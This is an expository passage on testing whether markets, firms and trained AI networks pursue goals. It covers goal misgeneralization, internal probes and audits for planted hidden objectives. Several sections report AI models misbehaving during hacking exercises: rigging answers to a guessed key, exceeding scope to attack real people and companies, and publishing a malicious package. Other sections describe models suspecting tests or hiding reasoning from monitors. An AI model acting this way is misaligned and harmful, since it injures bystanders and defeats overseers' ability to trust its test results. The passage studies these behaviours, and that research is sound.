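If the board follows the majority on every question, it will conclude that the product meets both conditions but refuse to launch it. To be consistent, it could vote only on affordability and demand and let those votes decide. It would then launch a product that two of its three directors think it shouldn't. A market has no such procedure. Traders can leave their disagreements unresolved because each decides only what to buy and sell.

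### Applying the tests to markets and firms

On the predictive account, a double auction might have the goal of achieving the possible gains from trade. That goal predicts who will end up with the goods far better than chance, even when programs bid at random. But the rule "match the highest bid with the lowest asking price" is about as short and also predicts the trades, so the auction is a borderline case, like the thermostat. The goal of reaching equilibrium predicts less well, because the price moves away from equilibrium in some markets.

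To apply the causal-influence test, suppose the exchange's software started giving each item to the lowest bidder instead of the highest. The random programs would bid as before, and the goods would tend to go to the buyers who valued them least. That market doesn't adapt, so efficiency isn't its goal. Human buyers would change their bids, but each would do so to get a bargain.

We can also change how trading affects everyone's welfare while barely changing how it affects the traders. Suppose each trade in a lakeside town earns the buyer and seller $5 each but now causes $30 of pollution damage, spread equally over 1,000 residents. Each trader bears only 3 cents of that damage, so trading goes on as before, even though every trade leaves the town $20 worse off. The first welfare theorem doesn't apply because it assumes that people's choices affect others only through prices. The market responds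 to what benefits its parts, as does selection, which can lower the mean fitness of a population.

On the historical account, the rules of a market can have a function. The function of a rule at a wheat exchange might be to help farmers and millers find each other or to bring in fees, depending on why the founders kept it. Many markets survive because each trader finds it worth coming back, so it is harder to find a history that would give the whole market the function of benefiting everyone in it.

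The tests can give clearer answers for firms. Suppose two bakeries both charge 30% more than their costs, which happens to be the most profitable price. One has a manager who studies the sales figures, while the other charges 30% because its founder did. Assuming that they maximise profit predicts both bakeries' prices equally well until a cheaper rival opens nearby. The first bakery then cuts its prices, while the second keeps them the same until it closes. By the causal-influence test, only the first was pursuing profit, although the local bakery trade as a whole adapted when the second closed. On the historical account, the second bakery's pricing could also be directed at profit if bakeries that charged other amounts had gone out of business.

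The first bakery's goal may still be its manager's. The owners could test this by paying the manager according to the number of loaves sold instead of the profit. If prices then fell so far that profits suffered, profit had been a means to the manager's bonus. If the bakery kept setting the most profitable price under one manager after another, perhaps because its board checked every change against a written target, the goal would belong to the firm.

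## Trained networks: inferring a goal from behaviour

Reward only adjusts a network's weights, so its designers still have to find out what goal, if any, the trained network has. This differs from paying a bakery's manager a bonus for each loaf sold, which gives the manager a reason to want to sell more bread.

### Reward and what it leaves behind

Two networks that control cleaning robots illustrate Turner's argument that reward shapes a network without becoming its goal. One steers towards litter, while the other predicts what the scoring program will count and does that. If the program counts litter correctly, both networks earn the same reward, so training favours neither.

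One reply to Turner is that scoring programs make mistakes. If this one cannot detect litter under the rug, the second network can earn full marks with less work by sweeping litter there. Over a long training run, such mistakes would favour networks that track the score. But training can only strengthen what a network already does sometimes, so a robot that never considers the scoring program will never earn extra reward for doing so.

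That defence is weaker for language models, which were trained on a great deal of text about tests and marking. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives examples from the training of Claude Mythos 5 in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). In one episode the model settled on 7 as the correct answer but gave 6 because it thought the answer key probably had 6. A model aiming for the correct answer would have given 7, so the goal of scoring well explains this episode better. Such episodes were rare. A classifier flagged 2% to 3% of Mythos 5's training episodes for arguing around a constraint, and 15.5% of those involved guessing at the answer key, which is a few episodes in every thousand.

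Anthropic also trained a variant of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8, in a way that encouraged it to exploit faulty scoring. In a simulated hacking exercise that the model could not complete honestly, the variant attacked an unrelated company to get the answer in 38% of runs. None of the eight ordinary Claude models did so. Its training could have given the variant the goal of getting high scores, or taught it to look for shortcuts whether or not anyone is scoring.

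### CoinRun

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the standard example of a network whose goal differed from what it was rewarded for. Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained a network to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps past pits and monsters. The network earned reward only for touching a coin, which in training was always at the far right end of the level. A program generated the levels, so the network could not succeed by memorising one layout.

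Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places. The network still jumped the pits and dodged the monsters, but it often ran straight past the coin to the end of the level.

They also trained a series of networks on levels where the coin was sometimes moved, and sorted the later failures into two groups. In some runs the character died or got stuck, which suggests a lack of skill. In others it reached the far end without the coin, which suggests that it was skilfully doing something else. The second kind of failure became less common as the share of training levels with a moved coin grew.

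On the predictive account, "get the coin" and "go right" describe the original network equally well during training. Once the coin is moved, "go right" predicts the network's behaviour better. But "reach the end wall" predicts the same runs, and distinguishing it from "go right" would require a level that ends on the left.

By the causal-influence test, the original network was not pursuing the coin, because it went the same way even when that no longer led to the coin. A network trained with the coin in many places does better, because it heads for the coin wherever it appears. Yet it may resemble the mouse that follows the smell of cheese. If touching the coin began to lower the score, this network, with frozen weights and no memory of earlier games, would go on touching coins. More training would change that, so Kenton and colleagues would say that the network and its training procedure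 together pursue reward.

The historical account favours the coin. Training strengthened the habit of running right because running right led to the coin, so a network that runs past a coin has made a mistake. The network also meets Butlin's condition for agency, since it learnt from rewards that came many steps after its moves. But the coin was beside the wall in every training level, so Fodor's problem about flies and small dark things arises again. We can break the tie by looking at the scoring program, which checked only for contact with the coin. Someone who follows Neander would instead look at what the network can detect, and might conclude that its inner states were never about coins. Moving the coin in a few training levels changes the history as well as providing evidence, because running to the wall then sometimes fails to earn reward.

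### A procedure for language-model agents

Experimenters have a great advantage with a language model because they can save a conversation, change one line, and run the model from the same point a hundred times. A mouse, by contrast, is slightly changed by its first run through a maze. The owner could investigate the shop's refund assistant as follows.

1. List the candidate goals. The assistant may be trying to keep refunds low, settle claims correctly, end conversations quickly, or do whatever its instructions require. It may also just be writing what such letters usually contain.
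2. Find a case in which the candidates lead to different actions. If a customer has a valid claim and a long story, an assistant that wants short conversations should pay at once, while one that wants low refunds should argue. Another method is to add something useless that only one candidate would favour, as *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* did by leaving a key in a maze with no door.
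3. Change one thing, rerun the conversation many times, and compare the results with unchanged runs.
4. Check that the assistant noticed the change and was able to act differently.
5. Look for signs that it suspected a test.

The fourth step is easy to neglect. An assistant whose goal is to keep refunds low may still pay them as often as a generous one if it argues badly.

Everitt and colleagues (2025) built a measure around this problem in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*. As Rajcic and Søgaard describe it, the method first estimates what a model can do in controlled settings, then calculates the best behaviour possible with those abilities. The tasks required models to gather information, think hard and carry out plans. In simplified form, the score is:

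goal-directedness = (result achieved − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result)

Suppose two models both score 65 on a building task where random moves would score 20. If the first model's abilities would allow a score of 80, it gained 45 of a possible 60 points over random moves, so its goal-directedness is 0.75. If 65 is the best the second could do, its goal-directedness is 1. Everitt and colleagues found that models' goal-directedness was fairly consistent across tasks and differed from their task performance. Most of the models they tested, from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, did not use their abilities fully, and prompts urging them to try harder made only a moderate difference.

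The measure applies only to an assigned goal, so it cannot reveal one that nobody thought of. It also depends on the model performing at its full ability during the ability tests. A model that underperforms equally in both parts of the evaluation will seem less able than it is, and therefore more goal-directed.

### Many rewards, one behaviour

*Inverse reinforcement learning* works out from an agent's behaviour what reward the agent could be pursuing. The answer is rarely unique, as CoinRun shows. Suppose the coin lies at the end of a level 60 steps long. One possible reward gives 10 points for the coin and nothing else. Another also gives 1 point for each step right and takes 1 away for each step left. The same run is best under both, earning 10 points under the first and 70 under the second.

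If the coin is 30 steps along and touching it ends the level, the character should take it under the first reward. Under the second, taking the coin earns 40 points and running past it to the end earns 60, so the character should jump over it. If the bonus were only 0.1 points per step, taking the coin would earn 13 points and running past it would earn 6. Running past is better when 60 times the bonus exceeds 10 plus 30 times the bonus, so the bonus must be more than a third of a point. If we saw the character run past the coin, we could rule out the first reward, but the bonus could still be any amount above that threshold. To narrow the range, we would have to try the coin in other places.

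That calculation assumes that the character plays perfectly. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation* points out that classical methods make this assumption and later ones replace it with a particular model of random mistakes. If an agent makes other kinds of mistakes, the method may infer the wrong reward. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), Armstrong and Mindermann argued that choosing the simplest explanation won't solve the problem. "It wants X and always chooses well" is about as simple as "it wants the opposite of X and always chooses badly", and both predict the same actions.

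What an agent does depends on its beliefs as well as its goals. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot and colleagues (2025) asked how well an observer can use an agent's past behaviour to predict what it will do in a new situation. They assumed that the agent acts on an internal model of the world, and proved bounds on what the observer could predict. Suppose the assistant has always refused claims that came without a photograph, and such claims were usually false. It might believe that a missing photograph is always a sign of dishonesty, or only when the customer could easily have sent one. If the shop's upload page breaks, an assistant with the first belief will refuse every claim, while one with the second will keep paying. Last year's records fit both beliefs, so the owner could know exactly what the assistant wants and still be unable to tell from them which it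 will do.

### Consistent preferences

A more direct method is to ask models what they prefer. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues had language models choose between many pairs of outcomes, then looked for a utility function that fitted the answers. The more capable models answered more consistently, and the paper concludes that value systems were emerging in them.

Consistency rules out pure guessing. If a model tossed a coin to choose between each pair of three outcomes, A, B and C, it could answer in eight equally likely ways. Two of these are circular, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, so the model would contradict itself on about a quarter of such triples. But a model could also be consistent because it has learnt which outcomes people usually call better, just as an estate agent can rank houses consistently without wanting to live in any of them.

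The answers may also depend on the form of the question. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) found in *Randomness, Not Representation* that models' answers to surveys about cultural values varied greatly with how the surveys were presented. When a model is forced to choose between two outcomes, a slight lean, or a preference for whichever option comes first, can look like a value.

There is also direct evidence that a model's answers can differ from its actions. In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing Mythos 5's hacking skills when the model attacked a real person who had nothing to do with the exercise. It submitted malicious code to that person's software project and created fake accounts to press for the code's approval. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, reran the episode with simulated responses.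 They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to include up to 16 pieces of evidence that the person was real and outside the exercise.

After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when left to continue its task, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 edits. When a further section told it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Five other models also often attacked in situations where they said an attack would cause harm. A questionnaire would have been a very misleading guide to what these models were about to do.

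### Four break-ins and their explanations

In four incidents between January and July 2026, Claude models broke into real systems during hacking exercises. In each exercise, the model had to find a piece of secret text, called a flag, on a fictional organisation's computer. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left them connected.

In the most serious incident, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, a public site for Python software, expecting its fictional target to install it. Fifteen real machines installed it, and the model used a password leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database. Throughout, it described the internet as a simulation.

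At least three explanations fit this outline.

- It wanted to complete the exercise and sincerely believed that everything was simulated. Anthropic's first report, in July, took roughly this view.
- It wanted to complete the exercise and interpreted the evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue.
- It had some further goal, such as gaining money or access, and the exercise gave it an opportunity.

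The model's search for cryptocurrency gives little support to the third explanation, because the money was for a phone number, which the model needed to register an email address, which it needed for PyPI. When it found a free email provider, it went ahead with the package. Anthropic found no goal beyond the exercise in any of the incidents, and no attempt to hide what the models had done.

To decide between the first two explanations, Anthropic's researchers tested whether Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence. They showed each result from the incident, on its own, to fresh copies of the model, which judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly treated only about 1% of them as signs of the real internet, so it was able to recognise the evidence but was not using that ability.

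They then edited the record just before the model committed itself to the PyPI plan. Adding signs that the internet was real raised the share of runs in which the model acknowledged that it might be real from about 11% to 88%. Yet the model acted outside its permitted area in about 45% of runs with or without the added signs. If it had attacked only because it sincerely believed it was in a simulation, weakening that belief should have reduced the attacks.

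When a line of output stated outright that the host was live on the public internet, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by the original route, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do so. A model that wanted to harm real systems would have had no reason to stop. Mythos 5's behaviour fits a strong tendency to finish the exercise even when the host is probably real, but not when that is unmistakable.

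The model seemed to go outside the named systems partly because of what it was already doing. A reminder that only those systems were in scope stopped this in 90% of runs when it was the last thing the model had read, but in only 40% when the model took three more turns after the reminder. This looks more like a habit that a warning briefly interrupts than a decision that weighs a goal against a rule.

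Different edits worked on the other models. Claude Opus 4.7 had mistaken a real company for a fictional one with almost the same name, and knew that the company was real. The table shows how often the model acted against the company in reruns.

| Change to the record | Runs in which Opus 4.7 acted against the company |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A registration record showing that the business was years old | 67% |
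| A banner forbidding access | 23% |
| A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

More evidence that the company was real barely changed Opus 4.7's behaviour, but evidence that the attack was forbidden changed it a lot. So the goal "find the flag by any means it thinks it is allowed to use" predicts the model's behaviour better than "find the flag by any means".

A third model, which Anthropic uses only for research, had attacked strangers' computers after its own target shut down. When researchers gave it a command for ending the exercise without penalty, it used the command in every run within four turns of the shutdown. This suggests that the model had attacked partly because it had no accepted way to stop, and is hard to reconcile with a desire to break into things.

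The historical test is less conclusive. If training had selected biased reasoning for its effects, we might expect it to become more common as training went on. Milder forms appeared in Mythos 5's training, but they fell from 3.4% of episodes early on to 2.0% late. Anthropic had left out some exercises that rewarded the model for accepting that a task was impossible. A version later trained with more of these exercises averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, compared with 4.1 for the released model. More of these exercises could therefore have weakened the tendency, but Anthropic did not find out what had produced it.

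Järviniemi and colleagues reached a similar view of the AISI incident. Mythos 5's bad arguments always supported the conclusion that let it continue. For example, it inferred that the person it was attacking must be an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such files. Less capable Claude models made fewer of these errors, so a lack of ability does not explain them. Järviniemi and colleagues think the bias probably served task completion, but acknowledge that this is hard to establish.

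### When holding back shows little

They also ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises to see how often each would try to deliver malicious code to an outsider. When a model did not try, they looked for the main reason in its written reasoning.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason when it did not go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
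| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 have the same score, but GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it expected the attack to fail. It might have gone ahead with better skills or an easier target. We can learn little about a system's goals from a behavioural test if the system could not have acted on them, as with the CoinRun networks that died before reaching the coin.

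### Models that suspect a test

The figures for the newer Claude models may also be low because these models suspected that the exercise was an alignment test, meaning a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend. They considered this possibility much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of its runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not tell whether the newer Claude models had better goals or were better at recognising a test.

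*Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) compares the problem to psychology experiments in which people act differently because they know they are being studied. It warns that a model might behave well in a test to be released, or to avoid further training that would change its values. A model without such a plan might still have learnt that caution is the right answer in situations that look like tests. Either way, "behave well" and "behave well when tested" predict the same actions in every test the model recognises, just as "get the coin" and "go right" did in every training level.

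A model that suspects its surroundings are simulated can also look worse than it is, because it may do things that it would not do to real people. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of its runs that the results it was seeing were fabricated, which was true. Its attacks still broke the rules of the exercise, but they are weaker evidence of what it would do to someone it believed was real. Anthropic had the same problem when it simulated the PyPI incident. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about a third of runs, but only after concluding that the situation was fake.

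The problem is growing. In 96% of runs in tests for AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. A Chinese news report on the tests, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its thoughts. OpenAI found that its agents wrote down much less of their reasoning when they knew they were being monitored.

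A model can consider whether it is being tested without changing what it does. Anthropic tried to measure how often the suspicion does change a model's behaviour, using tools that read its internal activity. By this measure, suspicion shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 32% for Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company said little about which way those choices changed, or by how much. Without that information, a reader cannot tell how far to discount the model's good results.

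Researchers can vary suspicion just as they can vary the position of the coin. Anthropic did this on a small scale by asking Mythos 5, at various points in the PyPI incident, whether it might be causing real harm. The model's answers acknowledged this possibility 13% of the time, and 27% of the time when the question came with an assurance that the operators would not read the reply.

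## Trained networks: looking for a goal inside

When a model detects that it is being tested, its behaviour can't show what it would do when nobody is testing it. Researchers can try to get round this by examining the activity inside the network, because two goals that lead to the same behaviour in every test might still produce different activity.

### What would count as finding a goal

As a network runs, each of its units produces a number called an activation. Researchers often train a *probe*, a small classifier that uses some of these activations to predict something, such as where the cheese is. A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of the activations, while more complex probes can combine them in other ways.

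A probe's success proves little by itself. A picture of a maze shows where the cheese is, so a good enough probe could find the cheese from the picture without the network. A network may also hold information that it never uses. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) therefore say in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* that a network "causally represents" a plan only if a simple probe can read the plan and if changing the network's internal state changes the plan to match. We can adapt this idea to goals with three conditions.

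1. **We can read it.** The network's activations contain information about the target that a probe could not easily get from the input alone.
2. **The network uses it.** If we remove the information, the network gets worse at reaching the target.
3. **Changing it redirects the network.** If we substitute information about a different target, the network heads for that one instead, and does so competently.

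The last condition is the hardest to meet by accident, because many kinds of damage would make a network worse at finding cheese, but few would make it navigate skilfully to somewhere else.

A thermostat's stored setting meets all three tests. So does its sensor reading, since warming the sensor by hand makes the room colder, but nobody would call the reading a goal. So even when a signal passes, we have to ask whether it represents what the system is aiming at or only how things are now.

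### The cheese signal

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always in a small region at the top right. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top-right corner.

The network's choice between the cheese and the corner was partly predictable. In mazes where the routes to the two divided, always guessing "cheese" was right 71.4% of the time, and a formula using three distances was right 82.4% of the time. One of the three was the straight-line distance to the cheese, which mattered even after controlling for the number of steps to reach it. The network was thus more drawn to cheese just behind a wall than to cheese the same number of steps away but farther in a straight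 line, as if it were reacting to the sight of the cheese.

About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 grids, called channels, whose squares correspond roughly to places in the maze. In 11 of these channels, the activations were high where the cheese was. To find out whether the network used these channels, Mini and colleagues replaced the activations in them with those from another maze. The network's preferred move at the fork changed in 11% of cases when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and in 40% when it was in a different place. We shouldn't expect 100%, because the right next move is often the same for two positions of the cheese.

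The researchers then set a single activation out of 32,768 to a high value at a place where there was no cheese. The network often went there instead of to the real cheese. This worked best for places near its usual route to the top-right corner. Moving the real cheese worked better than changing the activation, so the network probably had other ways of tracking the cheese.

The cheese signal meets all three conditions to some extent, but it looks more like a thermostat's reading than its setting. A false signal on the left sends the network left, just as real cheese there would, so the edit may only have changed the network's information about where the cheese was. In another experiment that points the same way, Mini and colleagues subtracted the pattern that cheese adds to the network's activity, and the network often behaved as if it couldn't see the cheese. Adding the pattern a second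 time did not make the network more likely to go to the cheese, though we might have expected it to if the pattern controlled how strongly the network was drawn to cheese.

### Plans in a Sokoban player

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto marked squares but can't pull them, so one push against a wall can make a level impossible. A type of network called DRC learnt to play well from rewards alone, with no built-in model of the game's rules or method of planning. It solves more levels if it has extra time before its first move.

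In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict, for each square, which way the network would next push a box off it, if at all. Together, these predictions form a set of routes from boxes to targets. Probes given the network's activity did far better than probes given only the board. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some levels, the network dropped a route that turned out to be blocked and formed a longer one.

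Bush and colleagues also built levels with a short route, which the network would normally take, and a long one. They added the pattern for "never" along the short route and the pattern for the correct direction at the start of the long one. Depending on the layer they changed, this made the player walk the long way in 90% to 99% of levels and push a box the long way in 56% to 81%. Random patterns of similar size worked about 30% of the time for walking and 4% to 32% for boxes.

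Taufeeque and colleagues ran a stricter test on difficult levels that they had not designed for it. The table shows how well probes could read four kinds of information, on a scale from 0 to 100, and how often changing that information changed the network's behaviour to match.

| What the probe predicts | Reading score | Behaviour changed to match |
|---|---|---|
| Which way each box will go | 86.4 | 49.3% |
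| Which way the player will go | 72.3 | 7.1% |
| Which box the player will move next | 74.2 | 5.5% |
| Which target the player will fill next | 54.3 | 4.6% |

The probe for the next box read its information fairly well, but changing that information had almost no effect. The probe may have picked up a by-product of the network's planning instead of something the network acts on.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found evidence for this explanation by reading the channels directly. Some channels stand for a single direction, so a high value at one square of a "right" channel means that a box there will go right. The earlier probes had mixed these channels with others that only correlated with the route. Changing only the channels for the player's movements redirected the player in 53.2% of cases, compared with 20.7% for the older probe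 on the same measure. Erasing what all 59 route channels had carried over from earlier steps lowered the network's success rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels.

They could also see how the network plans from its weights. Some connections extend a route by one square at a time. Walls produce negative values, which travel back along a blocked route and erase it. If two directions compete at the same square, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

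So the network has plans that meet all three conditions, but a plan is not a goal. Someone whose usual road to the shop is closed will take another road and still buy milk. Similarly, when researchers forced a poor plan on the network and then stopped interfering, it usually worked out a better one and followed that, so their edits had changed the plan but not its purpose.

The goal is harder to locate. Some channels mark the target squares, and the weights start routes from those squares, but neither team reported a state that represents having every box on a target. The 2024 study looked for a signal of how good each plan was and found none. The 2025 study argues that the route channels partly serve as such a signal, because targets raise their values and obstacles lower them. It concludes that the network is a mesa-optimizer. But Hubinger and colleagues reserved that term for networks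 that search for ways to achieve an explicitly represented objective. Someone who agrees with Cummins that a machine can execute an instruction without representing it could therefore accept all the 2025 study's findings and still deny that this network qualifies.

### A language model on a grid

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* used behavioural tests and probes to study GPT-OSS-20B, a language model whose weights OpenAI has published. The model received a grid written as text, with symbols for walls, open squares, its own position and a goal square. Its instructions were to reach the goal in as few steps as possible, choosing one move at a time.

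The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and from open floors to mazes with only one route. The model chose the best move less often as the grids became larger and more crowded. Its performance did not change significantly when the researchers reflected or rotated the grids, flipped them along the diagonal, or swapped the start with the goal. A model that relied on going right, like the network in CoinRun, would have done much worse on the reflected grids.

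Keys had more effect. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When there was a key but no door, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. When two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the model collected the key 67.3% of the time. The researchers suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games. The instructions may also have contributed, because they explained what keys do and stressed that the model needed one to open a door.

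To look for an internal map, the researchers recorded the model's activity just before and just after it reasoned about its move. They trained a probe to predict what was in a square from this activity and the square's coordinates. Before the reasoning, a non-linear probe was right about 70% of the time, and 75.7% of the time on 11-by-11 grids, where a linear probe was right only 39.1% of the time. The non-linear probe usually found the goal but also marked several squares around it as the goal, and it often missed walls. The map was therefore blurred, though the probe's best guess for the goal was on average less than two squares from the real one. After the reasoning, accuracy fell to about 60%, perhaps because the model no longer needed the whole map once it had chosen a move.

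A bad move might mean that the model isn't trying to reach the goal, or that it is trying but has the wrong map. We can't tell which from behaviour alone, so the researchers checked each move against the best moves on the true grid and on the decoded map.

| Grid size | Moves that were best on the true grid | Moves that were best on the decoded map | Bad moves on the true grid that were best on the decoded map |
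|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 97.3% | 90.1% | 48.3% |
| 9 | 95.2% | 88.2% | 42.4% |
| 11 | 84.1% | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| 13 | 79.4% | 78.5% | 64.5% |
| 15 | 78.7% | 78.5% | 60.1% |

On average, 82.5% of moves fitted the decoded map, including 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the true grid. The researchers take this as evidence that many failures came from a poor map and not from a lack of goal-directedness. But the moves fitted the true grid slightly better, at 86.9%. Also, between 61% and 87% of the moves that looked wrong on the decoded map were right on the true grid, depending on the grid's size. And on an open floor two of the four moves are often equally good, so some random mistakes would match the map by chance. A wrong map is a plausible explanation for some failures, but the decoded map is at best a rough copy of whatever the model was using.

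When the researchers let the agent and goal be in any of several likely places on the map, the map accounted for more moves than the true grid did. This could mean that the model's moves reflect uncertainty about those positions. But we would also expect this result from a looser test, since almost any move is a good one for reaching some nearby square.

Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves all at once, so it couldn't use its earlier predictions to fill in later ones. Just after the model's reasoning, this probe got the next move right 66.5% of the time, compared with 41.5% before the reasoning and 25% for guessing. Longer plans were harder to predict. Before the reasoning, the probe got all of the next five moves right in 7.3% of cases, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing.

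The weakest results came from changing the model's activity. The researchers took pairs of grids that called for different moves and copied activity from one run into the other. Copying a single layer did not change the model's move in any of 456 runs, while copying every layer at once always changed it. But copying every layer of activity on the grid's text is almost the same as showing the model the other grid, and copying every layer just before the answer is close to copying the answer. So the study found information about the goal that a probe could read, but it did not find a particular state that redirected the model.

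Even the readable part may not be a goal, since a model asked to describe the grid would presumably also keep track of the goal square. Researchers could check this by telling the model to avoid that square. If the decoded map looked the same as when the model was told to reach it, the probe would have decoded the square's location, and researchers would still have to find what made the model go there.

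### Training a classifier to recognise goal-directedness

Another approach is to look for goal-directedness without naming a particular goal. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera proposed comparing random policies, policies that are nearly optimal for a random reward function, and policies that are nearly optimal for a *sparse* reward function, which gives reward in only a few situations. An agent with sparse rewards may have to look many steps ahead, so they treat its policies as the most goal-directed.

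They train a classifier on equal numbers of policies from two of these sources. If the classifier assigns a new policy probability p of coming from the more goal-directed source, the policy's score is p / (1 − p). A probability of 0.8 gives a score of 4, so the more goal-directed source is four times as likely as the other to produce that policy. In small artificial worlds, the best clue was whether a policy stayed in place, which the more goal-directed policies did less often.

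Xu and Rivera then adapted the idea to LLaMA-2-7B, a language model from Meta. They trained some copies to predict every piece of text in a set of maths problems, and others to predict only one randomly chosen piece per text. They trained a classifier to distinguish the two groups by their internal activity, then tested it on copies trained with a different set of problems. It rated copies trained on one piece per text as the sparsest, followed by those trained on ten pieces and then those trained on every piece.

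Rajcic and Søgaard object that such a classifier learns from examples of goal-directed systems and has no exact criterion for what makes them goal-directed. This is a serious problem for the language-model experiment, because predicting one piece of a text takes no more account of consequences than predicting all of it. It is therefore unclear why the copies trained to predict one piece should be more goal-directed. The classifier may instead have learnt to recognise how much feedback each copy received. Xu and Rivera call their evidence preliminary.

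Rajcic and Søgaard also tested a version of this themselves. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learnt. The classifiers did no better than chance. Their explanation is that networks can achieve the same goal in so many ways that no common sign of it exists. The result is a good reason to doubt that a probe trained on one set of networks will work on unrelated ones. It is weaker evidence against looking inside a single network, because the Sokoban researchers read activity instead of raw weights and checked their findings by changing that activity.

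### Searching for a planted objective

A search for a goal is easier to judge when somebody already knows the goal. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, deliberately gave a language model a hidden objective. They taught it about mistakes in the automatic scoring used to train such models, then trained it to exploit some of them. Four teams of auditors investigated the model without knowing the objective. Three found it, using methods that included examining the model's internal features, provoking it into revealing answers, and searching its training data. The team that failed could use the model but not inspect its weights or training data.

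The audit shows that a hidden objective can be found, but not every successful method found it inside the model. Training documents about scoring mistakes, for example, are part of the model's history. An internal feature that responds to such mistakes meets the first condition, but a model that merely knew about them might have that feature too. Auditors would still have to show that changing the feature changes what the model tries to do.

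### Why a world model is not a goal

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that any agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals must contain a *world model*, meaning a set of estimates of how likely each action is to lead to each result. The agent's choices encode this model, so researchers could recover it from them.

The theorem concerns agents that accept goals as instructions, such as "reach the kitchen, then pick up a cup". The depth of a goal is the number of steps of this kind that the agent must complete in order. Suppose that for every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. If an action really leads to some result with probability P, we can then estimate P from the agent's choices with an error no greater than:

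√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For example, if P is 0.5 and the agent is perfect at goals up to depth 51, the error is at most 0.1. If the agent achieves only half the best possible success rate, the same bound requires goals up to depth 101.

The method offers the agent a choice between two goals. Suppose a robot's button turns on a light 70% of the time. We tell the robot to press the button 100 times, but first to choose whether its goal is for the light to come on more than 50 times or at most 50 times. A competent robot will choose "more than 50". If we repeat the choice with higher numbers, it will switch to "at most" at 70, so we can learn the probability from its choices without looking inside it or asking what it believes.

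The proof assumes a world with a limited number of states, all visible to the agent, and fixed probabilities. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that can't see everything and to agents with a narrower range of goals. But the original theorem gives no useful estimate of the world's probabilities for agents that pursue only immediate results. Richens and colleagues proved that such an agent can choose perfectly without revealing any of them.

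A world model is different from a goal. Two assistants might predict equally well how customers will react to a refusal, while one uses the prediction to save the shop money and the other uses it to keep customers happy. The theorem's method needs the goals as an input, since we have to know what the robot is trying to do before we can learn about the button from its choices. Richens and colleagues also point out that they proved only that the agent's policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses the model to plan.

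The theorem does suggest a use for world models in the search for goals. If researchers could recover an agent's world model, they could use it in inverse reinforcement learning to ask what the agent would be trying to achieve if that model were true. The GPT-OSS-20B study did roughly this with its decoded maps.

### When the search finds nothing

Suppose auditors search a shop's refund assistant for an internal state that represents the goal of keeping refunds low, and find none. The assistant may not have that goal. This is the most likely explanation if it also readily pays doubtful claims and its behavior doesn't change when the cost of a refund does.

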